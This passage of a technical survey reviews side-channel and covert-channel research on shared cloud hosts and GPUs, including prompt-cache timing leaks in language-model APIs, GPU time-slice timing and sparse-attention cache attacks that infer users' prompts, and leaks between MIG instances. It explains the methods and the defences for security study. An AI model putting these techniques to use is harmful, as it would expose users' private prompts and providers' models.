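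No one has run a comparable test of the attacks on neural networks by Yan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and Cloud Run doesn't let containers have the huge pages that Liu and colleagues used. Still, the noise may not prevent these attacks. At 11.5 accesses per millisecond, another program touches a given cache set about once every 87 microseconds. If those accesses were evenly spread, an attack that checked the set every microsecond would get a false signal in about one check out of 87. A network repeats its access pattern for every input, so an attacker could average many runs, but it is unknown whether that would be enough to identify a model.

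Amazon's published security design for EC2 had dismissed last-level Prime+Probe attacks as impractical. The experiment shows that they can work in a commercial cloud, at least against code with a known weakness on the kind of Intel server processors that Cloud Run mostly used. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud vendors still doubt that attackers can get onto the victim's host or overcome the noise.

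### What a provider can change

Providers can hide details of their hosts to make it harder for attackers to confirm that they share a machine with the victim. Private networks defeated the 2009 tests, but researchers found new tests that used memory and the processor's counter. Ristenpart and colleagues had warned that hiding information would slow a determined attacker but not stop them.

Random placement doesn't help much either. It removes the patterns that attackers exploit, but it also spreads the attackers' programs over many hosts. By the formula above, an attacker needs 688 machines for a 99.9% chance of finding one of ten victims among 1,000 hosts. Varadarajan and colleagues estimate that this costs $114 more than using ten machines.

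A scheduler can instead try to keep customers apart. Azar, Kamara and colleagues (2014) formally modeled this problem in *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds*, where a provider packs virtual machines onto servers while limiting an attacker's chances of sharing a server with a victim. Shao and colleagues propose a simpler rule, Double-Dip, which puts a customer's new function on a host where that customer is already active, if there is room, and otherwise on the host with the fewest customers.

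In a simulation, the defence lowered the attacker's success rate compared with a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's. The rate fell from 49.5% to 5.6% with five attacker accounts, and from 100% to 30.6% with 50. The benefit therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open accounts, which a provider can control by checking identities and setting limits for new customers.

Only a host reserved for one customer rules out sharing a machine with other customers. Ristenpart and colleagues recommended in 2009 that providers offer such hosts, and several now do. Shao and colleagues priced a service that handles 30 million requests a year. On Amazon, the cheapest reserved host cost $323 a month, compared with $17 for functions on shared hosts. On Azure, the monthly figures were $444 and $33.

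Simulators make it easier to compare such rules, but the results depend on how success is defined. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator for cloud functions, counts an attack as successful if the attacker and victim share a server at any point. That overstates the risk of secrets leaking, because even the fast attack on Cloud Run needed to share a server with its victim for 19 seconds.

### What customers share when they rent GPUs

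The placement experiments don't show how easily an attacker could get onto a GPU customer's machine. There are fewer GPU hosts, which should help the attacker, as it did in EC2's and Google's smaller data centres. But GPUs are expensive, and providers often limit how many a new account can rent. At the $3 an hour per GPU that Yan and colleagues assumed, renting 900 for an hour would cost $2,700.

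Reaching the host may not be enough, because many customers don't share the GPU itself.

- **Whole GPUs.** The large providers' standard GPU machines give the customer one or more complete GPUs. The biggest take up an entire server, usually with eight GPUs, so no stranger is on the host at all. A customer with one GPU may share the rest of the server with others.
- **Fractions of a GPU.** Some providers sell part of a GPU as a virtual GPU. Azure has offered a sixth of an NVIDIA A10, and Amazon an eighth of an L4. Here strangers can end up on the same chip. These products are mostly for graphics and small models.
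- **MIG instances.** NVIDIA's documentation recommends MIG to cloud providers with several customers per GPU. It promises each instance separate memory paths and predictable speed. In the large clouds, customers more often divide a GPU they have already rented, so the neighbours belong to the same organisation.
- **Time-sliced GPUs in Kubernetes.** Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers on a cluster. NVIDIA's documentation says that containers that share a GPU in turns have no memory or fault isolation from one another. One container can use up the memory or cause others to fail, although each program still has its own address space. A company that uses this for its own teams is trusting them not to interfere with each other.
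- **Serverless GPU containers.** Cloud Run has offered GPUs since 2024, after the placement study. It attaches a whole GPU to each container. An attacker who repeated the study's strategy might reach the victim's host but would have a different GPU.

NVIDIA's promises cover memory, faults and speed, but much less of what a neighbour could infer from timing, which is what matters for side channels. It is fairly unusual for two strangers to share a GPU in a public cloud, and it happens mostly where a provider sells fractions of one.

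Co-location is easier on university and company clusters than in a public cloud. Many of these clusters use the Slurm scheduler, which normally gives each job its own GPU but can let several jobs share one. Users can often see who is running jobs on which machine, and can request a particular machine by name. On a shared workstation, everyone logs in to the same computer. An attacker who already has an account doesn't need to launch hundreds of programs, and the chance of co-location may be close to 100%. However, there are far fewer possible attackers, and the administrator knows who they are.

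### Customers who share only a model service

Many AI customers send prompts to a company's language model over the internet instead of renting a machine, and the company runs their requests on shared servers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) examines a leak between these customers caused by the service's own software.

A language model does a lot of computation on a prompt before it produces the first word of an answer. To save time, a service can store the results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the reply faster. If all customers share one store, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same opening text.

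The audit tested for shared caches using ordinary requests. The researchers sent a prompt several times from one account so that the service would store it, then sent prompts with the same beginning from a second account and measured the response times. They compared these times with those for new, random prompts and calculated how likely the difference would be if the service had no cache. They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The evidence was weaker for short prompts and for prompts with only a short stretch in common. Model size made no clear difference.

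Individual response times can overlap, and requests may miss the stored copy. The researchers sent one prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Eight of the replies took between 78 and 118 milliseconds, while two took 36 and 38. The two fast replies began with the same five numbers, which differed very slightly from those in the slower replies. The service may have reused stored work that it had originally calculated in a slightly different way.

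The service brings customers' requests together, so the attacker doesn't have to land on a particular host. The attacker measures only how long their own request takes, so they don't need telemetry either. However, they have to guess the victim's text, and each guess puts the guessed text into the cache. A second try soon afterwards would be fast whether or not the victim had sent that text.

The main risk is to customers' prompts, but the timing also revealed information about a model's architecture. A service can reuse its computation on an opening that prompts share only if that computation doesn't depend on later words. This is true of decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, but not of some other designs used for embeddings. The researchers concluded from the timing that OpenAI's embedding model was probably a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.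 This coarse form of model fingerprinting required only an ordinary customer account.

A provider can prevent this leak between customers by keeping a separate cache for each one, though it then has to repeat some work. OpenAI's current policy is not to share prompt caches between organisations. Colleagues who use the same organisation's account could still learn about each other's prompts.

### Attacks outside research

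The evidence that these attacks work comes from researchers, who almost always attacked their own accounts. There is no well-known public case of a criminal or an intelligence agency getting onto a cloud customer's host and using a side channel to steal a secret or identify a model.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The attacker uses an ordinary account and launches ordinary programs, so the victim may notice nothing unusual. In 2009, the test for a shared host needed at most two network packets to the victim. A provider is more likely to spot an attack, because hundreds of containers that start together and do no useful work look odd. But it might treat them as ordinary abuse and never learn their purpose.

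Attackers also have simpler options, such as a stolen password or a badly configured storage folder that gives them the model file itself.

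## Two programs sharing one undivided GPU

An attacker on a shared workstation can tell when their own GPU work finishes late, even if the administrator restricts the performance counters and hides every device reading. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack by Kim and colleagues, uses these delays to recognise which neural network another user is training. Unlike Leaky DNN, it needs no performance counters, only an ordinary CUDA program and CUDA's timing functions.

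### Measuring another program's turn

Under time slicing, a program's turn on the GPU ends early if it runs out of work. NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how long a turn can last, so Kim and colleagues measured it. They timed an empty loop on the GPU at gradually increasing lengths, both alone and beside another program. Up to 2 milliseconds, the other program didn't affect the loop's running time. At 2.1 milliseconds, the loop no longer fit into one turn, and its running time jumped by roughly the length of the other program's turn. All three GPUs they tested had the same limit.

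The spy program runs a loop that is slightly too long for one turn, so it has to wait for the victim once before it can finish. On an RTX 3080 the loop takes 2.5 milliseconds by itself, and the measurement adds about 0.2 milliseconds:

measured time ≈ 2.5 ms + victim's turn + 0.2 ms

If a run takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds, and if it takes 4.5, the turn lasted about 1.8. The spy repeats this measurement thousands of times. Different layers give the GPU jobs of different lengths, so the sequence of turn lengths depends on the network's design, and a classifier can learn which sequence belongs to which network.

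Long jobs make the signal less clear because the GPU splits them into turns. If the victim submits a 3-millisecond job, the GPU runs it in turns of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds, and the spy may measure either one. In tests, longer loops that spanned two or three of the victim's turns gave noisier results.

The empty loop makes almost no use of the caches, memory or arithmetic units, so the attack doesn't depend on competition for any of them. Partitioning the caches or hiding the counters would do little to stop it. The spy does need a clock that keeps running during the victim's turn. On GPUs of the RTX 4090's generation, the chip's cycle counter stops while another program runs, but CUDA's timing functions include the wait.

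The spy uses little of the chip but much of its time, because even an empty loop keeps the victim off the GPU. If the victim always used full turns and got one or two for each 2.5-millisecond loop, its training would take roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. The paper doesn't report the actual slowdown. Users who normally had the GPU to themselves would probably notice, but those on a shared machine might assume a colleague was running a large job.

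### Twenty candidate models and a changing background

The victims trained 20 image models with PyTorch's standard example program, on 4,000 images from the ImageNet collection. Each recording covered one epoch, a single pass through those images. Kim and colleagues say they recorded 100 epochs of each model to train the classifier, but they also give a total of 20,000 recordings, which would be 1,000 for each model. They tested the classifier on 100 new epochs of each model, 50 with the same images and 50 with different ones.

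The average F1 score was 94.40% across three successive generations of GPU, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. It was 94.80% when the attacker used the same images as the victim and 94.00% with different ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training data. The paper doesn't report changing the batch size, the number of images the GPU processes together. A different batch size would change the length of the GPU's jobs, so an attacker might have to guess the victim's batch size or make recordings at several sizes.

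The noise test used an RTX 4090 with up to three copies of a benchmark program running in the background. The table shows the F1 score for each combination of background activity.

| Background programs during preparation | One during the attack | Two during the attack | Three during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| Two | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| Three | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

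The nine scores average 73.74%, but the six from tests in which the number of background programs changed average 67.67%. The highest score came from the test with the most background activity, so more activity didn't always make the attack worse. Training one classifier on recordings with several levels of activity might recover some of the loss, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

Even the worst of these scores is far better than guessing among 20 models. However, the background programs were identical copies of one benchmark that repeats the same kind of calculation. A background program that trains another neural network would probably be a harder test, because the spy would measure a mixture of two changing patterns and couldn't easily tell which program was running at a given moment.

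### What MPS hides and what a browser prevents

Kim and colleagues repeated their timing test with MPS switched on, alongside a program that multiplied matrices. The delays disappeared because the two CUDA programs no longer took turns. They didn't test the attack on neural networks under MPS. They argue that people who train networks have little need for MPS, because one training job can usually keep a GPU busy.

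The spy could still monitor a web browser's page rendering, because graphics programs can't join MPS. The spy's average accuracy at identifying which of 200 websites Chrome had opened was 93.56% with MPS and 92.11% without it. Turning on MPS would therefore protect a neural network from this attack, but not web browsing.

MPS also doesn't prevent attacks that measure delays caused by contention. Motta cites earlier work in which Miao and colleagues inferred what a neighbouring program was doing through components such as the GPU's video encoder and memory controller, even under MPS.

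Kim and colleagues argue that a malicious web page couldn't practically run TIMESLICE-SANDWICH. They expect the browser's compiler to remove a loop that does nothing, and the page can't turn off that optimization. The timers used in earlier browser attacks on GPUs pause during other programs' turns. WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, can offer timestamps on some systems, but it doesn't guarantee that they match the GPU's scheduling. The researchers don't report trying to build a browser version, but on present evidence the attacker has to get a native program onto the machine, which is a much stronger assumption than getting someone to open a page.

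### A new classifier for each type of GPU

Motta's attack relies on contention for particular parts of the chip. One of his two spy programs fetches data through the texture units, which GPUs use to read images. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory into the small, fast memory inside its processing blocks. The two programs would interfere with each other if they ran together, so he runs them in separate sessions and combines the results. The victim therefore has to keep doing the same kind of work through both sessions.

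He tested the attack on an RTX 3050, an RTX 4070 and an RTX 5070, with 30 workloads in five categories: convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, diffusion models (which generate images) and cryptocurrency mining. When he retrained the classifier for each GPU, the F1 score for identifying the category was above 0.90 on all three. His lowest score, 0.63, was for the harder task of telling similar models apart and doesn't reflect a loss from switching GPUs.

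Knowing a model's category helps an attacker fairly little, because on a machine that a company uses for language models, anyone could guess that a colleague is running a transformer. Information about the particular model would be more useful, and the results vary most in this area.

Motta subtracts the average delay from each short stretch of a recording and rescales the result, so that a faster or slower GPU doesn't shift the whole signal. He still has to retrain, so the pattern of delays must depend on the hardware in ways that rescaling doesn't remove.

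Retraining isn't a serious obstacle if the attacker can buy or rent the same type of GPU. But Motta describes experiments with only one card of each type, as do Kim and colleagues. An attacker would train the classifier on one card and attack another, perhaps with different cooling and a different driver. High accuracy on the first card doesn't show how well the classifier would work on the other.

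### From the model's identity to the user's text

Contention on an undivided GPU can also reveal something about the text that a language model processes. *SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits sparse attention, a method of speeding up language models on long texts.

A language model's key-value cache stores a set of numbers for every earlier token. Normally the model reads all of them before it produces the next token. With sparse attention, it reads only those for the tokens that seem most relevant, which depend on the text. For example, when a query mentioned asthma instead of obesity, the model used different parts of the same instructions and therefore read different parts of the GPU's memory.

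The spy program can't read that memory, but it can detect which parts the victim uses. Before the attack, it finds places in its own memory that compete with the victim's for space in shared hardware. While the model processes the query, the spy checks how much of its own data the victim has displaced from the GPU's L2 cache to estimate how often the model used each page, a block of memory that holds the numbers for several tokens. While the model writes its answer, the spy checks the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recently used memory addresses, to see which pages the model used at each step. It then estimates which tokens within those pages the model used, and trained classifiers turn the pattern into a guess about the text.

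Chen and colleagues tested LongChat-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B on one NVIDIA L20 GPU, each with three kinds of sparse attention. They report inferring attributes of the query with an average accuracy of 90.9% and the tokens of the answer with an average accuracy of 87.3%. The attributes included the user's illness, from a list of 60, and blood type, from a list of eight. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 98.8% for illness and from 55.2% to 99.8% for blood type, depending on the model and the kind of sparse attention.

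The classifiers did only about 2.5 percentage points worse with the measured signals than with a perfect record of the tokens the model had consulted. Most of their errors therefore came from the limits of what these patterns reveal, not from noise in the spy's measurements.

However, the accuracy figures apply to a narrow task, and a free conversation would be much harder to reconstruct. For the healthcare tests, the researchers used templates to turn lists of attributes into queries, so the test queries probably resembled those used in training. To recover an answer, the classifier chose each token from a set the attacker had collected for that task, not from the model's whole vocabulary, so it can't recover a word missing from that set, such as an unusual name.

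Larger memory pages might also weaken the attack. The researchers tested pages of 5 to 20 tokens by grouping the tokens in records of the model's true choices. With 20 tokens in a page, accuracy for healthcare attributes fell to 57.45% unless the attack also estimated the pattern within each page. According to the paper, a token takes up 10 to 30 kilobytes in each layer, and a GPU's memory pages can be as large as 2 megabytes. A page of that size would hold roughly 70 to 200 tokens, far more than the researchers tested.

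### How realistic the language-model attack is

Chen and colleagues make the following case that an attacker could meet these conditions:

- Serving systems such as vLLM and SGLang increasingly use sparse attention, because people give language models longer texts.
- Many open-source applications begin every request with the same public instructions, and the server keeps the stored numbers for those instructions between requests.
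- A server runs for a long time without restarting, so those numbers stay in the same memory pages and the attacker's preparation remains useful.
- The spy slows the victim by less than 8%, which users could mistake for ordinary variation.

This description fits some servers but not others. If a company kept its instructions private or changed them for each user, the attacker would lose the fixed text it monitors. Restarting the server would probably force the attacker to match memory locations again.

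Preparation takes little time by comparison. The researchers needed about an hour of model time to collect queries for the attribute classifier, and between 12.7 and 19.5 hours to collect answers for the token classifier. An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights or its sparse-attention settings can send queries to the victim's own service and record the signals. This method reduced average accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it requires access to the service as well as the GPU.

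Sharing the GPU is the hardest condition to meet. The paper says the attacker could be a local user or another customer whose job the provider has placed on the same undivided GPU. Strangers seldom share a GPU in a public cloud, so the attacker is more likely to be a colleague on a company or university machine.

### Many users on one server

A production server normally uses continuous batching, which adds new requests to the group the GPU is processing as soon as earlier ones finish. Each step of the model then handles tokens from many users. Although Chen and colleagues describe their tests as "real-world LLM serving settings", they report no test with continuous batching or many simultaneous users. They also say the attack keeps over 90% of its effectiveness under realistic system noise, but the paper contains no data for this claim.

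Batching could do serious damage to the signal. Suppose each request consults 10% of the tokens in the shared instructions, and the requests choose independently. The share of tokens that at least one of n requests consults is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The server would use 10% of the pages at each step with one request, 57% with eight, and 97% with 32. The spy sees only whether the server used a page, so at 32 requests almost every page would look busy at every step. Real requests overlap in the data they use, which would leave more pages unused than this calculation suggests. Even then, the spy would have to work out which user had caused each access. New queries would also arrive while the server was still answering earlier ones, so the two stages that the attack measures separately would overlap.

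Batching may be less of a problem for an attacker who only wants to identify the model. All the requests pass through the same layers in the same order, so the order of the GPU's jobs stays much the same. How long each job takes would still change with the number of requests. Kim and colleagues didn't test this because their victims were training models, not serving them. Motta included models running inference, but on standard datasets rather than on a server with many users.

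### An attack that still needs telemetry

Some recent attacks on shared GPUs would fail if administrators hid telemetry. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shares a machine with a language model but runs nothing on the GPU. It reads the whole GPU's power draw from an ordinary account while the victim runs in a MIG instance. The attack doesn't depend on two programs competing for an undivided GPU.

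It targets a newer kind of language model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state. The tested model also sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. A user's earlier messages affect which experts process later text, even if that later text is public.

The attacker asks the service to process the same public text for the victim's session and 15 copies of a known session. If the victim's session uses different experts from the known session, the GPU has more separate jobs to run and takes longer to finish. The attacker estimates the extra time from when power draw drops, and uses that estimate to guess the victim's age.

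The age guesses for 60 synthetic authors were off by 9.64 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for guessing the median age. This is a small improvement, and the attacker had unusual control. The service let the attacker add text to the victim's session, though not see the model's replies, and processed that session in the combination the attacker needed. On a busy server, other users' requests would also change the running time.

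An operator can stop this version of the attack by hiding the power reading. Fu and colleagues say that NVIDIA responded to an earlier power attack, *Energon*, by recommending that operators disable telemetry in MIG and confidential-computing deployments. But on their test machine, an ordinary program in a container with its own small MIG instance could still read the whole GPU's power draw.

### What the defences would cost

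Making CUDA's timing functions less precise would inconvenience developers, who use them to tune their programs, and it wouldn't stop every attack. Chen and colleagues' L2 cache method, Invalidate+Compare, doesn't need a precise clock, because it compares values in the spy's own data to find out whether the victim has displaced them.

Another option, suggested by Kim and colleagues, is to give every program turns of equal length, so that the spy always measures the same delay. They say a Kubernetes feature can do this, but they report no test of the defence. Hiding the victim's activity completely would require the GPU to stay idle when a program finished early, so a program that needed only 0.5 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond turn would waste three-quarters of it.

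The system could instead change the maximum length of a turn when it suspected an attack, which would disrupt the spy's calibration, but it would first have to detect the spy. Existing detectors look for unusual numbers of events such as cache misses, and the spy's empty loop causes very few. A detector might look for a program that runs the same tiny job repeatedly, but the researchers didn't build one or measure how often it would flag an innocent user.

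Chen and colleagues tested a defence for sparse attention that replaces some of the model's selected tokens with random ones. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B on financial questions. ROUGE measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and higher scores are better.

| Selected tokens replaced | Average attack accuracy | ROUGE score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.12% | 0.48 |
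| 10% | 84.92% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 79.85% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 72.68% | 0.16 |

This is a poor trade, because at the strongest setting the answers lost two-thirds of their ROUGE score and the attack was still right almost three-quarters of the time. A server could also read extra pages to disguise the ones it needs, or switch off sparse attention and consult every token. Both would preserve answer quality but give up some or all of the speed that sparse attention provides. The slowdown would be small for short prompts and much larger for the long documents that sparse attention is meant to handle.

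Kim and colleagues reported their attack to NVIDIA, which replied that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a significant loss of performance. It advised users with highly sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU by using the isolation features of recent server chips, such as MIG. The three cards in the study are consumer models without MIG, so their owners would have to control who can run programs on them.

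## GPUs divided between tenants by hardware or virtualisation

NVIDIA's advice about TIMESLICE-SANDWICH was to put a boundary between programs that don't trust each other. On a single GPU, the two main ways to do this are virtualisation, which gives each tenant (a user or customer of the shared machine) a virtual machine with its own GPU driver, and MIG, which gives each tenant its own part of the chip. The attacker and victim still share a physical device, so some signals get through. Researchers attacking neural networks across these boundaries have so far mostly recovered a model's name or the length of its answer.

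### Virtual machines without performance counters

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, tested an attack by one virtual machine on another. Earlier attacks had used the GPU's performance counters, but virtual machines typically couldn't read these, so this one relied on timing. The attacker's machine repeatedly ran a tiny GPU program that read a number from a random place in memory, squared it and wrote it back. The more the victim used the GPU's memory and arithmetic units, the longer the program took.

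One such timing gives very little information, so they recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings for each workload and trained classifiers on statistics such as the average and skew. The best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.95 at distinguishing an idle desktop, a 4K video and a game. They also identified five known image networks without a mistake. This is fingerprinting within a very small, fixed set of candidates, though the paper calls it extracting the model.

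The set-up also made the attack easier. The GPU was the small graphics unit inside an Intel desktop processor, with enough memory for only two virtual machines, so no third tenant could add noise. Some networks used the GPU much more heavily than others, which would have helped the attacker tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much of the GPU one virtual machine can use, so that heavy and light networks look more alike. This would waste capacity whenever the other machines were idle.

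Research on NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, which cloud providers are more likely to use, came later. Jin and colleagues developed a form of Prime+Probe for these GPUs' translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations, and used it to spy on a game and web browsing. Researchers had already found a TLB leak between MIG instances.

### What MIG divides

Virtual GPUs normally have separate memory but take turns on the same compute units. MIG gives each instance its own compute units, its own section of the L2 cache, and its own memory controllers and routes to memory. Programs in different instances don't wait for each other to finish a turn, so the timing attack by Kim and colleagues has no such delays to measure.

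GPU instances also can't normally push each other's data out of the L2 cache. *Behind Bars* confirms this for ordinary reads and writes on an H100. The chip emptied the cache for every instance only when a program ended its session on the GPU. Most programs end their session only once, so this is of little use to an attacker.

Other parts of the system remain shared, or let effects through:

| Part of the system | Separate for each MIG instance? |
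| --- | --- |
| Compute units, L2 cache space and memory controllers | Yes |
| Last level of the address-translation store | No on the A30 and A100; NVIDIA says it has mitigated the leak on Hopper chips |
| Memory barriers, which keep memory operations in order | No; a barrier in one instance can affect timing in another |
| Counters that decide when to move data on the GH200 | No |
| GPU driver | No, if the tenants are containers on one operating system |
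| PCIe connection between the CPU and GPU | No |
| Power reading for the whole GPU | No |

NVIDIA doesn't promise to isolate everything in this table. MIG's guarantee doesn't cover the PCIe connection, for example, which attackers can use. According to Fu and colleagues, the *Veiled Pathways* attack (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reads the connection's throughput from another instance and identifies the victim's language model. *Behind Bars* argues that such attacks have little to measure once a model fits in the GPU's memory, because answering requests then sends very little data over PCIe. Training a model, or running one that is too large for the GPU, sends much more. An operator can hide the throughput reading, but contention on the connection would remain.

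### Address translations on the A30 and A100

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that the A30 and A100 had three levels of translation lookaside buffers, which store recent address translations. All MIG instances shared the third level, although NVIDIA had said that each instance had a separate path through the entire memory system.

They used this to build what they believe is the first attack on MIG, a covert channel between two instances. The receiving program repeatedly reads pages of its own memory. A read takes fewer than 850 clock cycles if the page's address translation is still in the buffers, and more than 1,250 if the sending program has pushed it out. The sender disturbs one half of the shared buffer to send a 0 and the other half to send a 1. The channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2% errors, or 18 kilobits per second with no errors.

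Zhang and colleagues also tested their covert channel on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rents out MIG instances. They opened several accounts and got three instances on the same A100. The channel's speed hardly changed, falling to 25 kilobits per second only when the sender's instance was also training a network.

To use the covert channel in a real attack, someone would have to plant the sender in the victim's software. The researchers give the example of a tampered machine-learning framework that leaks the trained model. At 31 kilobits per second, sending the weights of ResNet-50 would take about seven hours at four bytes per weight, and sending those of a language model with seven billion parameters would take about six weeks at two bytes each. If the victim's machine has an internet connection, the planted program could send the weights much faster over that.

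Without a planted sender, the shared buffer revealed much less. The second-level buffer, which instances don't share, can hold translations for

2,048 entries × 16 pages × 2 MB = 64 GB

of memory. No instance on these chips had more than 40 GB, so an ordinary program rarely needed the shared third level once it was running.

The researchers therefore watched the first 30 seconds of training, when the software was loading the model and data. In a study they call preliminary, they identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks the victim was using. A framework's name isn't much of a secret, but other attacks require the attacker to know it.

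The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no substantive update before publication. They also built a defence that uses a spare MIG instance to monitor the shared buffer and flood it with noise when a program appears to be signalling. The defence didn't slow other tenants' programs, but the provider can't rent out the spare instance.

### Memory barriers on Hopper chips

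*Behind Bars* describes a leak between instances on the H100, which has the second generation of MIG. The leak involves memory barriers, which make a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. The researchers first noticed it when they profiled one program and NVIDIA's profiler counted barriers issued by a program in another instance.

Ordinary users can't usually run the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect that an unprivileged program could time. One type of memory read became about 0.7% slower while another instance was starting a rapid series of GPU jobs, and the timings were steady enough to detect the change.

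On the H100, starting a GPU job triggers barriers automatically. In one test, GPT-Neo 1.3B started about 19,000 jobs to process a single request. Different models start jobs in different patterns, which an attacker can detect from another instance.

The experiments covered 20 language models, with 300 three-second recordings of each and a range of prompts. The classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.28%. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attack also recovered the number of tokens the model had written, because each additional token takes another step. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the count was exactly right 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate for some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, which processes its prompt too quickly to leave a clear signal.

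These results assume that the victim handles a fixed number of requests at once, usually one. If several users' requests run together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't tell whose answer it was. The researchers argue that people mostly use MIG instances for light, personal work, where one request at a time is common. That is plausible for a developer trying out a model, but less so for a company serving a small model to all its staff from one instance.

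The attacker and victim also had the GPU to themselves in the fingerprinting tests. The researchers did test how other tenants affected a covert channel that used the same signal. Its capacity fell from 1.57 kilobits per second to 0.77 when two other programs were each starting 3,000 jobs a second. This suggests that fingerprinting would be less accurate on a busy GPU, but it doesn't show how much less.

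The H200 had the same leak, and changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference. NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of a fix for Hopper chips, but told them that its newer Blackwell chips have stronger isolation that weakens the signal.

### Why a covert channel is weaker evidence

The researchers also tested the older A30 and A100, where barriers in one instance still affected timing in another. Starting a GPU job doesn't trigger a barrier on these chips. The covert channel still worked because the sending program can trigger barriers in other ways, such as by copying memory repeatedly, but the side-channel attacks failed because running a neural network mostly involves starting jobs.

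A covert channel's sender is designed to use the operation that leaks, but a victim's program may never use that operation, or may use it the same way whichever model is running.

A faster covert channel doesn't necessarily make a better side channel. Zhang and colleagues built a covert channel about 20 times as fast as the one in *Behind Bars*, but their side channel identified only the victim's framework. The side channel in *Behind Bars*, which used memory barriers, revealed the model and the exact length of its answers.

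### Moving data between CPU and GPU on the GH200

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes two leaks between MIG instances on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a 72-core CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can access the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The chip therefore counts how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region of the CPU's memory. When a region's count reaches 256, the driver moves the most recently accessed 64 KB page in that region to the GPU's memory.

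A program can't read these counters, but it can tell when one of its own pages has moved, because reading the page becomes faster. The chip has only 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and all the MIG instances share them. If one tenant uses enough regions, it takes over a counter another tenant was using, and that tenant's count is lost.

In the first covert channel, the receiver reads a page almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the last few reads. The page moves if the sender did nothing, which signals a 0, and stays where it is if the sender took the counter, which signals a 1. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

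To find regions that share a set of counters, both programs use huge pages of 512 MB, which a provider might not allow.

The second leak comes from the host's driver, which MIG tenants on the GH200 share because they run in containers. The driver handles requests to move memory pages in the order they arrive, so one tenant's requests can delay another's. A covert channel based on this delay carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

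These speeds include the bits that arrived wrong. The figure for *Behind Bars* is a capacity, which allows for errors:

capacity = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

R is the raw speed and e is the share of wrong bits. The formula gives a capacity of about 7,500 bits per second for the 8,500 bit-per-second channel and about 6,100 for the 8,100 bit-per-second channel. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes the only errors are flipped bits, whereas real channels can also lose or duplicate bits.

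### What the GH200 attacks recovered

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used both leaks to identify programs from a fixed list.

| Victim's program | Programs on the list | Leak used | Best F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU benchmark, changed to keep its data in CPU memory | 10 | Shared counters | 94.5% |
| NVIDIA sample program | 25 | Driver delay | 93.6% |
| Language model | 20 | Driver delay | 93.7% |
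| CPU benchmark | 25 | Driver delay | 89.0% |

The result for the ten GPU benchmarks is the weakest evidence of a practical attack, because the researchers changed the victims' programs. The counters track only the GPU's use of CPU memory, and the original programs didn't use CPU memory in a way that would have exposed them. Some real programs might, such as a language model that runs out of GPU memory on long texts, but the researchers didn't test this.

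The result for CPU benchmarks is more surprising because those victims weren't using the GPU. The researchers explain that moving a page requires a lock on a program's memory map, and that the driver must wait if the program is changing that map. But Linux gives each program its own lock, so a victim's lock shouldn't delay the attacker's pages. General competition for the CPU or its memory might explain the result better. If so, other tenants' CPU work would also add noise to the attack on language models.

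The 20 language models were small, with at most about three billion parameters each. The researchers recorded each model 100 times, for 48 seconds each time, on a GH200 at CloudLab, an academic research facility.

They then tested whether a classifier trained on the first GH200 would work on a second one, rented from the cloud provider Lambda, with different driver and CUDA versions. It identified the model correctly in 72% of cases, compared with 5% for random guessing. Few of the attacks on neural networks have been tested on a second machine in this way.

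The 72% may still overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each machine, apparently using recordings of all 20 models on both. An attacker who could only observe one victim wouldn't have such a balanced set from the target machine. The test also used only one type of chip, and the paper's reviewers thought it unclear whether the attacks would work on other designs.

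The classifier in the transfer test relied on the burst of activity when the victim loaded its model, so an attacker who arrived later might have to wait for a restart, as with the memory readings on a Jetson.

### Estimating the length of a conversation

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated the combined length of a model's prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They describe this as the prompt's length, but the 20 prompts contained only 8 to 18 tokens each, while the answers had 9 to 128, so the attack mostly measured the answer's length.

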